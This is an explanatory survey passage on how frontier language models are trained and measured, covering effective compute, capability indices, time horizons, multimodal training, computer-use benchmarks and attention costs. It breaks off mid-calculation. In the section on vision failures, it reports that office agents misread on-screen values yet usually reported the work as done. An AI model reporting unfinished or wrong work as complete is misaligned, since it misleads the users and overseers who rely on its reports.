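# Multimodal training, long context and memory, agents, and recursive self-improvement as drivers of language model progress

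## How frontier language models are built and how their progress is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It can write essays, solve equations and operate a computer when it is run repeatedly, with each chosen piece added to the text. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

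For years, the most reliable way to improve a language model was to use more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Developers still do this, but they also train models on images, audio and video, give them longer inputs and memories, train them to work through tasks with many steps, and use them to help build their successors. It is hard to tell how much each of these four methods has contributed, because they appeared in the same models at about the same time. Any estimate depends on how models are built and how their improvement is measured.

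### From corpus to product

Developers begin with a very large corpus of web pages, books and code, and cut it into tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and writes: a piece of a word, or a patch of an image in the form of the same kind of vector (a list of numbers). Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, is then a single exercise that runs through the whole corpus. The model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ so as to lower

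L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and T is the number of tokens. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and this is why the stage can absorb so much of it.

Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually switch to a smaller, selected corpus with more code, mathematics and long documents. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a broad shift from uncurated web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data (text that other models wrote), aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well. At this stage, developers also often lengthen the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account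 at once. It makes sense to treat this stage as part of pretraining because the training objective has not changed.

The result of this training is the base model, which can continue almost any document in the same style. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will usually translate the fourth. But if the prompt is only a question, the model may well produce five more questions, because exam papers look like that. The formula above rewards probable text, whether or not it is true or useful, and does not reward finishing a task. A base model therefore has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably apply it, follow an instruction, stop when the work is done, or go back to fix a mistake it made ten steps earlier.

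Post-training covers all the training that follows pretraining. Part of it is imitation, in which developers apply the same next-token objective to examples of good answers. The other large part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The verifier can be a test suite, a known answer, a proof checker or another model. One complete attempt, from the first token or action to the last, is called a rollout. If the verifier accepts four of sixteen rollouts on a mathematics problem, the update raises the probability of the token sequences in those four and lowers it for the other twelve. After many such problems, the model's behaviour can differ considerably from anything in the example answers. RL contributes much to the abilities of reasoning models, which write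 out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Users rarely interact with a model directly. They usually reach it through a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies tools and controls what the model sees. An agent is a model that works in such a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it stops. Each pass through the loop uses inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. The evaluation procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates how much of this setup can be adjusted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tries a harness on a small set of tasks and adjusts it where failures look spurious. Only then does it give the agent six runs at each test task, up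 to a limit on tokens and time.

"Capability gain" can mean two things. A developer may have produced a model with new parameters that does more under the same conditions, or someone may have obtained more from the same model by using a better harness, more reasoning tokens, or more attempts. The second kind of gain can be large. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a verifier can pick out a correct one, five attempts succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵) without any change to the model. Real attempts are not independent, however. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Five attempts therefore help only with that last third.

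### The four pathways

The word pathway stands here for any of the four routes to higher capability besides plain scaling. They enter the process at different points.

| Pathway | What it consists of | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Training on, and use of, images, audio and video as well as text | Mainly pretraining; also post-training, and use wherever the input is a picture or a screen |
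| Long context and memory | Longer inputs, and stored information that outlasts one context window | Network design and late pretraining for the window; largely the harness for memory |
| Agentic | Training and running models as agents on tasks of many steps | RL in post-training; the harness and inference compute in use |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI contributing to the development of better AI, which then contributes more | Every stage, but of the next model |

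The last row differs from the others because a model that writes training code, produces synthetic data or scores rollouts improves the recipe for training its successor rather than itself. The end point of this pathway would be fully automated research, but the definition also includes small contributions, such as helping developers debug. The rows also overlap. For example, an agent that operates a computer from images of the screen draws on the first three.

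### Effective compute

Plain scaling is the baseline for judging any pathway to progress. To compare other improvements with it, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data.

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computation to train a model with last year's recipe, and the model solves 60% of a test. Its researchers then find a better way to filter the data, and the new recipe reaches 60% with a third of the computation, a threefold efficiency gain. If the laboratory uses all 100 units on the new recipe, its effective compute is 3 × 100 = 300 units, and the model solves, say, 68%, which the old recipe would have needed 300 units to reach. An outsider who sees only the 68% cannot tell whether the laboratory improved its recipe or used three times as much computation.

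The example assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, but gains can vary with scale. Epoch AI's essay reports a controlled comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A single invention can therefore keep looking like new progress for as long as training runs keep growing. The essay also notes that existing estimates of efficiency gains (several-fold a year, with very wide error bars) do not fully capture improvements in post-training, because there are too few public figures on the compute used for it. This second problem matters more for the pathways, because much of the work on agents happens in post-training.

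### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, soon stops being informative, because the strong models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

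expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and the slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 more on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

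Here, D applies to a whole benchmark. The same curve also works for individual questions, giving the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. Epoch AI uses that version in a separate mathematics index, which appears in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

The fit estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the table of scores, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand. This works because the benchmarks overlap. Even if a weak and a strong model share no informative test, a chain of models in between connects them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In November 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian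 model*.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It is less clear how much improvement the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 represents. Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that such scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, because a small rise in score may accompany a large gain in real capability, or the reverse. This objection seems right about absolute amounts, but it applies less to a comparison of two trends on the same scale over the same range.

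Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number also hides specialisation. In their data, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A pathway that improves performance on one kind of task may therefore barely change the index. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. When Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

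### The time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks. The shortest took a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and others took eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length t of each. They then ran every model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve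 per model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This formula is the same as the ECI's, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while the ECI infers difficulty from models' scores. Fitting the curve gives β, its steepness, and h, the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings below the 50% horizon, or about five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of around 24 minutes and about a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, as the curve implies.

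The time a task takes humans is sometimes a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, where 29% of the lengths are expert estimates rather than measured times. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are factors of ten. Human times also depend on who does the task. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried errors in the human times through the whole analysis. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time moved by less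 than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

This is especially true at the top of the range, where there are few tasks left that a model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since updated the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

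Both measures are weighted toward work that is easy to score. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check, and the ECI draws heavily on programming and mathematics. RL is also easiest to apply in these subjects because results can be checked automatically. Models appear weaker on work without a clear score. METR's update includes some work of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that horizons projected from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. The calculation first converts ECI scores into horizons,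 so it inherits the errors of both measures, and the size of the gap could be far off. Its direction is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

The two measures also don't provide much of a check on each other. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of METR's horizons from their own capability scores with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). Agreement that close is reassuring about the arithmetic, but one would expect it from two measures that cover the same narrow area.

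### Cause and coincidence

Epoch AI estimates that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This difference is hard to attribute to RL alone because, according to Epoch AI's study of the acceleration, heavier RL, reasoning tokens and larger inference budgets all arrived within the same few months. The study's label "reasoning model" covers all three. One of its four measures, an index built on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five submissions and no external tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on, so this exception may hint at what drove the acceleration on the other three measures. It may also be due to having only about a year of earlier data.

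Controlled comparisons would give better evidence of whether each pathway caused a gain or merely arrived at the same time. Two training runs that differ in one ingredient can isolate that ingredient's effect, and running one set of parameters in two harnesses can distinguish a better model from better use of the same model. Without such comparisons, a gain should at least appear on the tasks the pathway would be expected to improve and be missing elsewhere. Training on images, for example, should improve map-reading more than algebra. Paired runs at frontier scale are expensive, however, and the companies that could afford them have reasons to keep the results private. METR had unusually deep access to one of these companies for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most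 informative.

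## Training on images, audio and video, and using them in tasks

Researchers have tested the effect of training on images by comparing pairs of models that differ only in whether their training included images. Such experiments are rare at the frontier, and the models tested are much smaller than commercial ones, but the results mostly agree. Training on images does little for text ability in general, helps somewhat with spatial reasoning, and matters a great deal when the necessary information is only in the image.

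### From pixels and sound to tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of vectors, so software has to turn an image into such a sequence. For example, it can cut a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and a learned matrix converts these numbers into one vector. In many designs, a vision encoder (a separate neural network) then processes all the vectors together, so that each one also reflects what surrounds its patch. Finally, a small network merges each block of two by two neighbouring patches into a single vector of the size the language model requires, which leaves 4,096 / 4 = 1,024 tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL works this way, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives its token count as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4).

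Models differ in how many tokens they use for an image. An image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL but only 256 in Google's Gemma 3, which averages each four-by-four block of patches into one token, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels in Qwen3-VL and 56 by 56 in Gemma 3. Processing fewer tokens takes less computation, but the averaging may make small print unreadable. The first Qwen-VL model resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and used a fixed number of tokens. Qwen2-VL and later versions use more tokens for larger images, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

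The language model receives the tokens in a single sequence, so each patch's position in the image has to be encoded separately. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a position encoding with three parts, for time, height and width. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine detail doesn't have to pass through the encoder's last layer.

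Video is a series of images, and the main decision is how many to keep. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens, and whatever happens between two frames is lost. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), Qwen3-VL adds written timestamps such as "3.0 seconds", which help the model locate events in time.

Software usually converts sound into a kind of picture first. It measures the energy at each pitch in short overlapping windows, typically 10 milliseconds apart, which produces 100 columns of numbers per second. An audio encoder then processes and merges the columns much as a vision encoder merges patches. If it merges four at a time, a minute of speech takes 1,500 tokens. A transcript of the same minute would take around 200 tokens but lose the tone of voice.

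Many of these models take image vectors as input, but the next-token loss applies only to text, so an image affects training only by making the words around it easier to predict. Models that also generate images need another objective, often diffusion, in which they learn to recover an image from a noisy version.

### A separate encoder, or one model from the start

The cheapest way to build a multimodal model is to attach a trained vision encoder to a trained language model and continue training on images with text. Designs with a separate encoder are called late fusion. Early fusion replaces the encoder with a single layer that converts image patches into vectors, and one network does everything else. The choice of design is separate from the choice of when to introduce images, because developers can also train an encoder and a language model together from the first step. Any model that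 trains on all its kinds of data from the start counts as native multimodal, whichever design it uses.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare designs. The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, and the usual training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with both text and images, and 10% plain text. In the main comparison, early-fusion and late-fusion models alike started from scratch. The researchers fitted the final loss with

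L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. For early fusion, α was 0.301 and β was 0.335, so doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 19% and doubling the data shrinks the third by about 21%. At the best combination of N and D for each budget, loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.049 in both designs. Ten times the compute therefore lowers it by about 11%, with or without an encoder.

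The best parameter count grew more slowly with training compute C for early fusion (C^0.526) than for late fusion (C^0.636). With 100 times the training compute, an early-fusion model should be about 11 times larger and a late-fusion model about 19 times larger. Smaller models take less compute to run, which favors early fusion. But the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their models, so a difference of 0.11 is not conclusive. All the images were 224 by 224 pixels. Early fusion needs many more tokens at higher resolution, so its advantage may not carry over to dense documents or computer screens.

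Shukor and colleagues studied when to introduce images by comparing training from scratch with starting from DCLM-1B, a language model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but could need as many as 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text and images. A developer that already has a strong language model therefore has good reason to add vision to it rather than start again.

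That shortcut seems to weaken visual ability. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers from Meta and Oxford trained every model on 1 trillion tokens and introduced images after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text. Most visual scores fell steadily as images were introduced later. But the later models also received less visual data, and the last received only a fifth as much as the first. To separate timing from quantity, a follow-up gave every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after different amounts of text. After more text training, the layers reserved for images were less active and less attention went to the image tokens, which the paper calls "vision laziness". The follow-up measured internal activity rather than accuracy, but together the two experiments make it likely that introducing images late does some harm beyond the effect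 of having less visual data.

Most recent open models introduce images early in training but keep a vision encoder. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), Kimi K3 is natively multimodal, with a vision encoder that its developer trained from scratch using next-token prediction, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trains jointly with a dedicated encoder. Youtu-VL 2.0 starts with an already trained encoder but mixes images and text throughout pretraining. This approach fits the evidence reasonably well, because when images are introduced appears to matter more than whether the model has an encoder.

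Models that generate images face a further difficulty, because the data they need for vision grows faster with compute than the data they need for language. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to predict text and generate images, and estimated how best to split compute between model size and data for each. With training compute C, the ideal amount of data grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. Compared with a model of 1 billion parameters, the ratio of vision data to language data would need to be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters and 51 times as high at 1 trillion, so no single model size and data budget would suit both. Mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, halved the gap between the exponents. Shukor and colleagues found almost no such gap between captions and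 plain text, probably because their models only had to write text about images.

### Effects on text ability

A model that learns something general about the world from pictures should do better on text alone. Wu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *More Than Seeing* (2026) with pairs of models at six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of image-text data, but one received the same meaningless filler vector in place of every image patch. The captions, data order and sequence lengths were identical, so any difference between the two models came from the pictures.

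Their loss on plain text differed by about a tenth of a percent at most, in either direction, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same. But on spatial reasoning problems described entirely in words, the largest model scored 44.25% with pictures in training and 39.87% without. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, accuracy was 27.6% with pictures in training and 21.0% without.

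The gain appears in map-like problems and not elsewhere, as one would expect if the pictures caused it. Its size is less certain. The advantage was 3.6 points for the model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points for two larger ones, and 4.4 points for the largest, and the researchers caution that their results do not establish that another run would reproduce the trend. Increasing model size also helped far more than adding pictures. Without any images, spatial accuracy rose from 15% in the smallest model to almost 40% in the largest. Pictures did not improve every part of planning. The image-trained model produced fewer legal plans that missed the goal, but about twice as many plans that failed because a move was impossible, such as picking up a block with another on top.

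In an earlier study with a similar set-up, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated that a multimodal model needs 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total compute to match the text loss of a text-only model when multimodal tokens equal 10%, 20% and 30% of the text tokens, respectively. Simply adding the multimodal data to the text-only run in the last case would have increased compute by 30% rather than 16.9%, so the multimodal data must replace some of the plain text. The filler experiment suggests that the captions and documents around the images replace it, since removing the images themselves left text loss unchanged.

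Other studies have found some competition between text and images. They measure it with perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without a similar amount of visual data. Adding video without text slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned images worsened it. They attribute the worsening to the captions, which are unlike normal prose. Captions written by other models differed most from the web text and worsened perplexity more.

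*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports less favourable results for video. In its smaller runs, learning to generate natural images raised text perplexity by 0.075 and video raised it by 0.052, while plain coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211. The paper's explanation is that complex images compete with language for the network's limited capacity. The two studies used different video data and training budgets, and the effects are so small that the disagreement over video hardly matters.

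The design of the network seems to matter more. When text and images shared every layer, pairing text with plain backgrounds raised perplexity by 0.272. The improvement of 0.211 came when text and images each had their own feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) but still shared attention. Tong and colleagues also found that separate feed-forward layers helped. Part of this benefit may come from having more parameters. Their model with separate layers had 2.3 billion in total, compared with 1.5 billion for the shared one, though both used 1.5 billion per token.

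Transfer in the other direction, from text to vision, is much stronger. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that, with visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text improved answers in every category of visual question. Learning to generate images gave little help with answering questions about them. This was tested with artificial scenes of simple objects, which made it possible to remove a single concept from one kind of training. A model trained on yellow objects only in image generation could not answer questions about yellow, but it later learned to do so faster than a model that had never been trained on yellow.

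### Pages and recordings as training text

Images and audio can also supply training material that text corpora lack. Models can transcribe scanned books and recorded lectures, and the resulting text can be added to an ordinary corpus, where it benefits even language models that only process text. However, the conversion loses information, especially from figures, tables and the layout of equations.

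Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*. They continued training four existing models on the same collection of scientific PDFs in two forms. One version of each model trained on text extracted by a document-reading model. The other trained on images of the pages to predict the visual features of the next patch. Both versions then went through the same fine-tuning and text-only tests.

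The page images did better than the extracted text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, their advantage ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points across the four models. They took about 20 billion visual tokens, compared with about 80 billion tokens for the text. The advantage was largest on material full of figures, equations and tables, and it disappeared on material that was mostly prose, which is consistent with the images preserving information that extraction lost.

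Some of the advantage of page images may reflect a weak comparison. Training on the extracted text lowered Qwen 3.5's GPQA score from 77.8% to 76.2%, while training on the page images raised it to 79.3%. About half of the three-point gap therefore comes from the drop with extracted text. On the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen 3.5 improved from 81.6% to 89.6% with extracted text and to 90.2% with images, so nearly all of the improvement came from training that both versions shared.

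*See the Text* (2025) reports a related result at a smaller scale. A model with 3 billion parameters improved more on plain-text tests after fine-tuning on pictures of text than after fine-tuning on the text itself. Neither experiment covers speech. They are good evidence that pages contain useful information that is lost when text is extracted, but not that this information accounts for much of the progress of frontier models.

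### Tasks that need the picture

Many benchmark questions about images can be answered without seeing the image, which can be checked by asking a model the same question with and without it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports this comparison for GLM-5.2, a large language model to which the researchers attached a vision encoder. Including the image raised scores by 24.4 percentage points on spatial relations and 20.2 on judging which of two points is nearer. On university-level accounting questions, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the figures contained data missing from the question text. On art questions, accuracy fell from 63.3% without the image to 56.7% with it.

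The art result points to a possible problem with multimodal benchmarks in general. A model can score higher by learning more facts about paintings, without getting better at vision. Only the difference between its scores with and without the image measures what the image contributes.

Images also help models predict the accompanying text during training, and larger models benefit more from the same images. In Wu and colleagues' filler experiment, hiding the images raised the loss on this text by about 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest. The images did not improve the models' prediction of ordinary text.

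Some of the new abilities are predictive as well as descriptive. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command written as text, and had it generate the next view. Software can use such predictions to guide a robot by comparing the predicted results of many possible movements with a picture of the goal. The model achieved competitive results with robot recordings making up only about 1% of its training data, and general video helped more than additional robot recordings did.

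### Cropping, zooming and drawing

A model can also work on an image while it reasons, if its harness provides the tools. For example, if the harness shrinks a photograph from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, a street sign 160 pixels wide becomes 40 pixels wide. That is slightly wider than one Qwen3-VL token, and the sign's lettering is probably unreadable. The model can then request a crop of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the original photograph, in which the sign is five tokens wide. The crop uses another 1,024 tokens, and the model has to select roughly the right area.

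The model can draw in a similar way, by writing a short program that adds a line to a geometry diagram or marks the objects it has already counted. The harness returns the result as a new image, so the model no longer has to keep those details in its written reasoning.

Crops recover detail that shrinking removed, but they do not help a model that misinterprets clear images. Reinforcement learning on visual problems appears to have a similar limit. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracked how much attention image tokens received during training. At first, the deeper layers attended mainly to text, even though the model's activations already contained useful visual information. RL steadily shifted attention towards the image. As the title indicates, this taught the model to use visual information it already had but did not improve its perception.

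### One click, from pixels to coordinates

Operating a computer from screenshots combines all of this. For example, a screen might measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with a Save button centred 1,530 pixels from the left and 330 from the top. The harness takes a screenshot and shrinks it to 1,024 by 576, which gives 32 × 18 = 576 tokens under Qwen3-VL's formula. The centre of the button is now at (816, 176), in the 26th column and 6th row of tokens.

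The model receives these tokens along with the user's instruction and a record of its earlier actions. It writes an action as ordinary text, in this case a click at x = 816, y = 176, predicting the digits of the coordinates one after another. The harness multiplies both numbers by 1,920 / 1,024 = 1.875, obtains (1530, 330) and sends a mouse click to the operating system. It then takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again. Some systems write positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, which changes only the multiplication.

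A button 30 pixels high on the real screen is 16 pixels high in the small image, half the height of the area one token covers. A click more than 8 pixels above or below the button's centre in that image misses. A miss may do nothing, or it may hit a neighbouring button and change the file, and the model can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot.

### Computer-use scores

The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, involving files, spreadsheets, creative software and system settings. A rebuilt version from July 2025, OSWorld-Verified, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks. gentic.news reports a human success rate of 72.4%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), in a single run of up to 100 steps per task and without a text description of the screen. Models have passed the human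 baseline, but people failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so passing it does not show that a model works reliably.

Developers' main results on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, give credit for partly finished tasks. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but 41.7% under strict scoring, as Steel's leaderboard notes. The strict figure is more useful to anyone who wants to hand over a whole job.

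These numbers are not precise enough to rank the models. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used a subset of tasks and simulated the delays of real use. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure for the same model. The human baseline of 72.4% comes from the older test, so it is not comparable with these scores.

An agent can work from screenshots or from an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and fields on screen that operating systems can provide, mainly for screen readers. It can also control many programs through code. An ideal comparison of pictures and text would give one model the same tasks and the same possible actions with each. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) comes fairly close. On 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint,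 the best models scored 98% with only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about 2 points more at a half to a third of the cost.

This comparison changes the available actions as well as the input, and scores of 98% leave almost no room for a difference. It shows that vision was not essential for these office tasks, since they could be done more cheaply with code. The distinctive value of screenshots is in software that an agent can't operate any other way, and a test built on Microsoft Office can't measure that.

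### Where vision still fails

The comparison with and without images also reveals failures of vision. When GLM-5.2 judged which of two surfaces was darker, seeing the picture lowered its accuracy by 14.1 points, to 28.4%. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* attributes this to the model's reasoning, which led it away from correct answers it would have given based on prior expectations. A smaller system based on Qwen3-32B scored 41.0% on the same questions after RL, so the failure was avoidable.

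A larger language model solves only part of the problem. The same study added vision to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 15 points on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with figures, but by only 8 points, to 52.6%, on six tests of basic perception. Knowledge and reasoning can compensate for weak perception on an exam question, but they help little in judging which point is closer to the camera.

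A final score on a computer-use task does not show where the agent went wrong, so *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Recurring failures included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to any subgoal. Better vision might fix the misplaced clicks but probably not the unrelated actions.

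Artificial Analysis found that even office agents with nearly perfect scores misread values on the screen. These errors accounted for most of the points they lost, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. A misread number in a spreadsheet can't be spotted by looking at it, so only checking the finished file against the source would catch it.

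## Longer context windows

A model can most easily check a finished spreadsheet against its source when both files fit in its context window. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), as does Gemini 4 Neon (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*). That is enough for about 750,000 English words, or 65 minutes of video at 256 tokens a second.

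Inputs of this length take a lot of computation and memory, and most methods of reducing these demands restrict which earlier text the model can attend to. Models also tend to do worse on long inputs than on short ones, so the size of the window is a poor measure of how much text a model can use well.

### The cost of attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. In each attention layer, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token at position t with the keys of all tokens up to t, and then averages their values with the weights

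wₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in each vector and the sum runs over all tokens j up to t. A text of n tokens therefore requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text that is a thousand times longer needs a million times as many.

This growth hardly matters for short texts, because the rest of the network does a fixed and much larger amount of work per token. For example, a model might have 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, and 64 query heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) of 128 dimensions in each layer. At two operations per parameter, everything except the comparisons takes about 140 billion operations per token. Comparing a token with one earlier token and adding in the earlier token's value takes 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 ≈ 2.6 million operations. The two amounts of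 work are equal when there are around 53,000 earlier tokens. For the millionth token, attention takes about 19 times as much work as everything else.

Memory is the other cost. A model that generates text needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and the software keeps them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If the example model has 8 key-value heads per layer and stores each number in 2 bytes, the cache takes

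2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

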